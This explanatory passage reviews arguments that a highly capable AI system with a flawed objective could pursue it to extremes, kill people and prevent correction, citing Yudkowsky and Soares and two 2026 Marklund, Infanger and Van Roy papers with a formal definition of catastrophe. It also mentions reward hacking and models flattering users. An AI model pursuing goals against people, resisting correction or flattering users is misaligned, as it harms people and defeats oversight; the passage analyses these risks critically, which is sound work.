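Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI draw a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training selects for behaviour and gives developers no direct control over a system's goals, so the goals of a system far more capable than people would probably match human wishes only loosely. The system would also have far more ways to pursue those goals than it had in training. Because people use resources and might interfere, the most effective ways would be unlikely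 to leave them alive. People would therefore have no second chance to correct the mistake.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, human survival would be a feature the measure omits, and the system would be strong enough to push it to its minimum. For the conclusion to follow from a flawed measure, the system must also pursue its goal to an extreme, and people must be unable to stop it or change the goal. None of the theorems about proxies shows that real systems will meet these two conditions.

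In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to prove a version of the argument. They study objectives that reward outcomes and ignore how a system achieves them. A robot with a random, untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They define catastrophe as a result below a threshold that lies between these two levels, so incompetent systems can't cause it.

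Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. As a simplified example, if only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the outcomes a system can reach is acceptable, its objective needs roughly 1,000 bits of information to single one out. A weaker system can reach fewer outcomes, so its objective may need much less information. The researchers also prove that limiting capability by the right amount leads to valuable results, and they note that most known reward hacking has been benign.

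The paper states that its results cover any objective produced by current industrial methods. But the system it analyses knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of an objective that never changes. Developers do change objectives when they notice a failure, as OpenAI did after its models began flattering users. Language models also learn from a large amount of human writing, which contains a lot of information about what people want. It is hard to judge whether that is enough, because nobody knows how many bits of information the real world would require.

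Earlier theory often measured performance against the best or worst possible result. Falling short of the best can still be an improvement, and the worst would require a system that was trying to do harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy therefore propose two other reference points. The baseline value B is what happens if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value O is the value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, an example would be a world with its blocks arranged at random. A result V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

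V ≤ η × O + (1 − η) × B

In a small grid world, the researchers calculated that B is about 7.8 and O is 0. A result of 3.9 is therefore catastrophic to degree 0.5, because the system has left people with half of what they would otherwise have had. A robot that knocks over a vase also produces a result below the baseline, but only very slightly.

The definition makes claims about catastrophe precise, but it can't show how likely a catastrophe is. It also averages over all possible outcomes. Suppose B is 100 and O is 0, and a system has a 10% chance of reducing the value to 0 and a 90% chance of raising it to 120. The average is 108, which is above the baseline, so deploying the system would not count as catastrophic to any degree.
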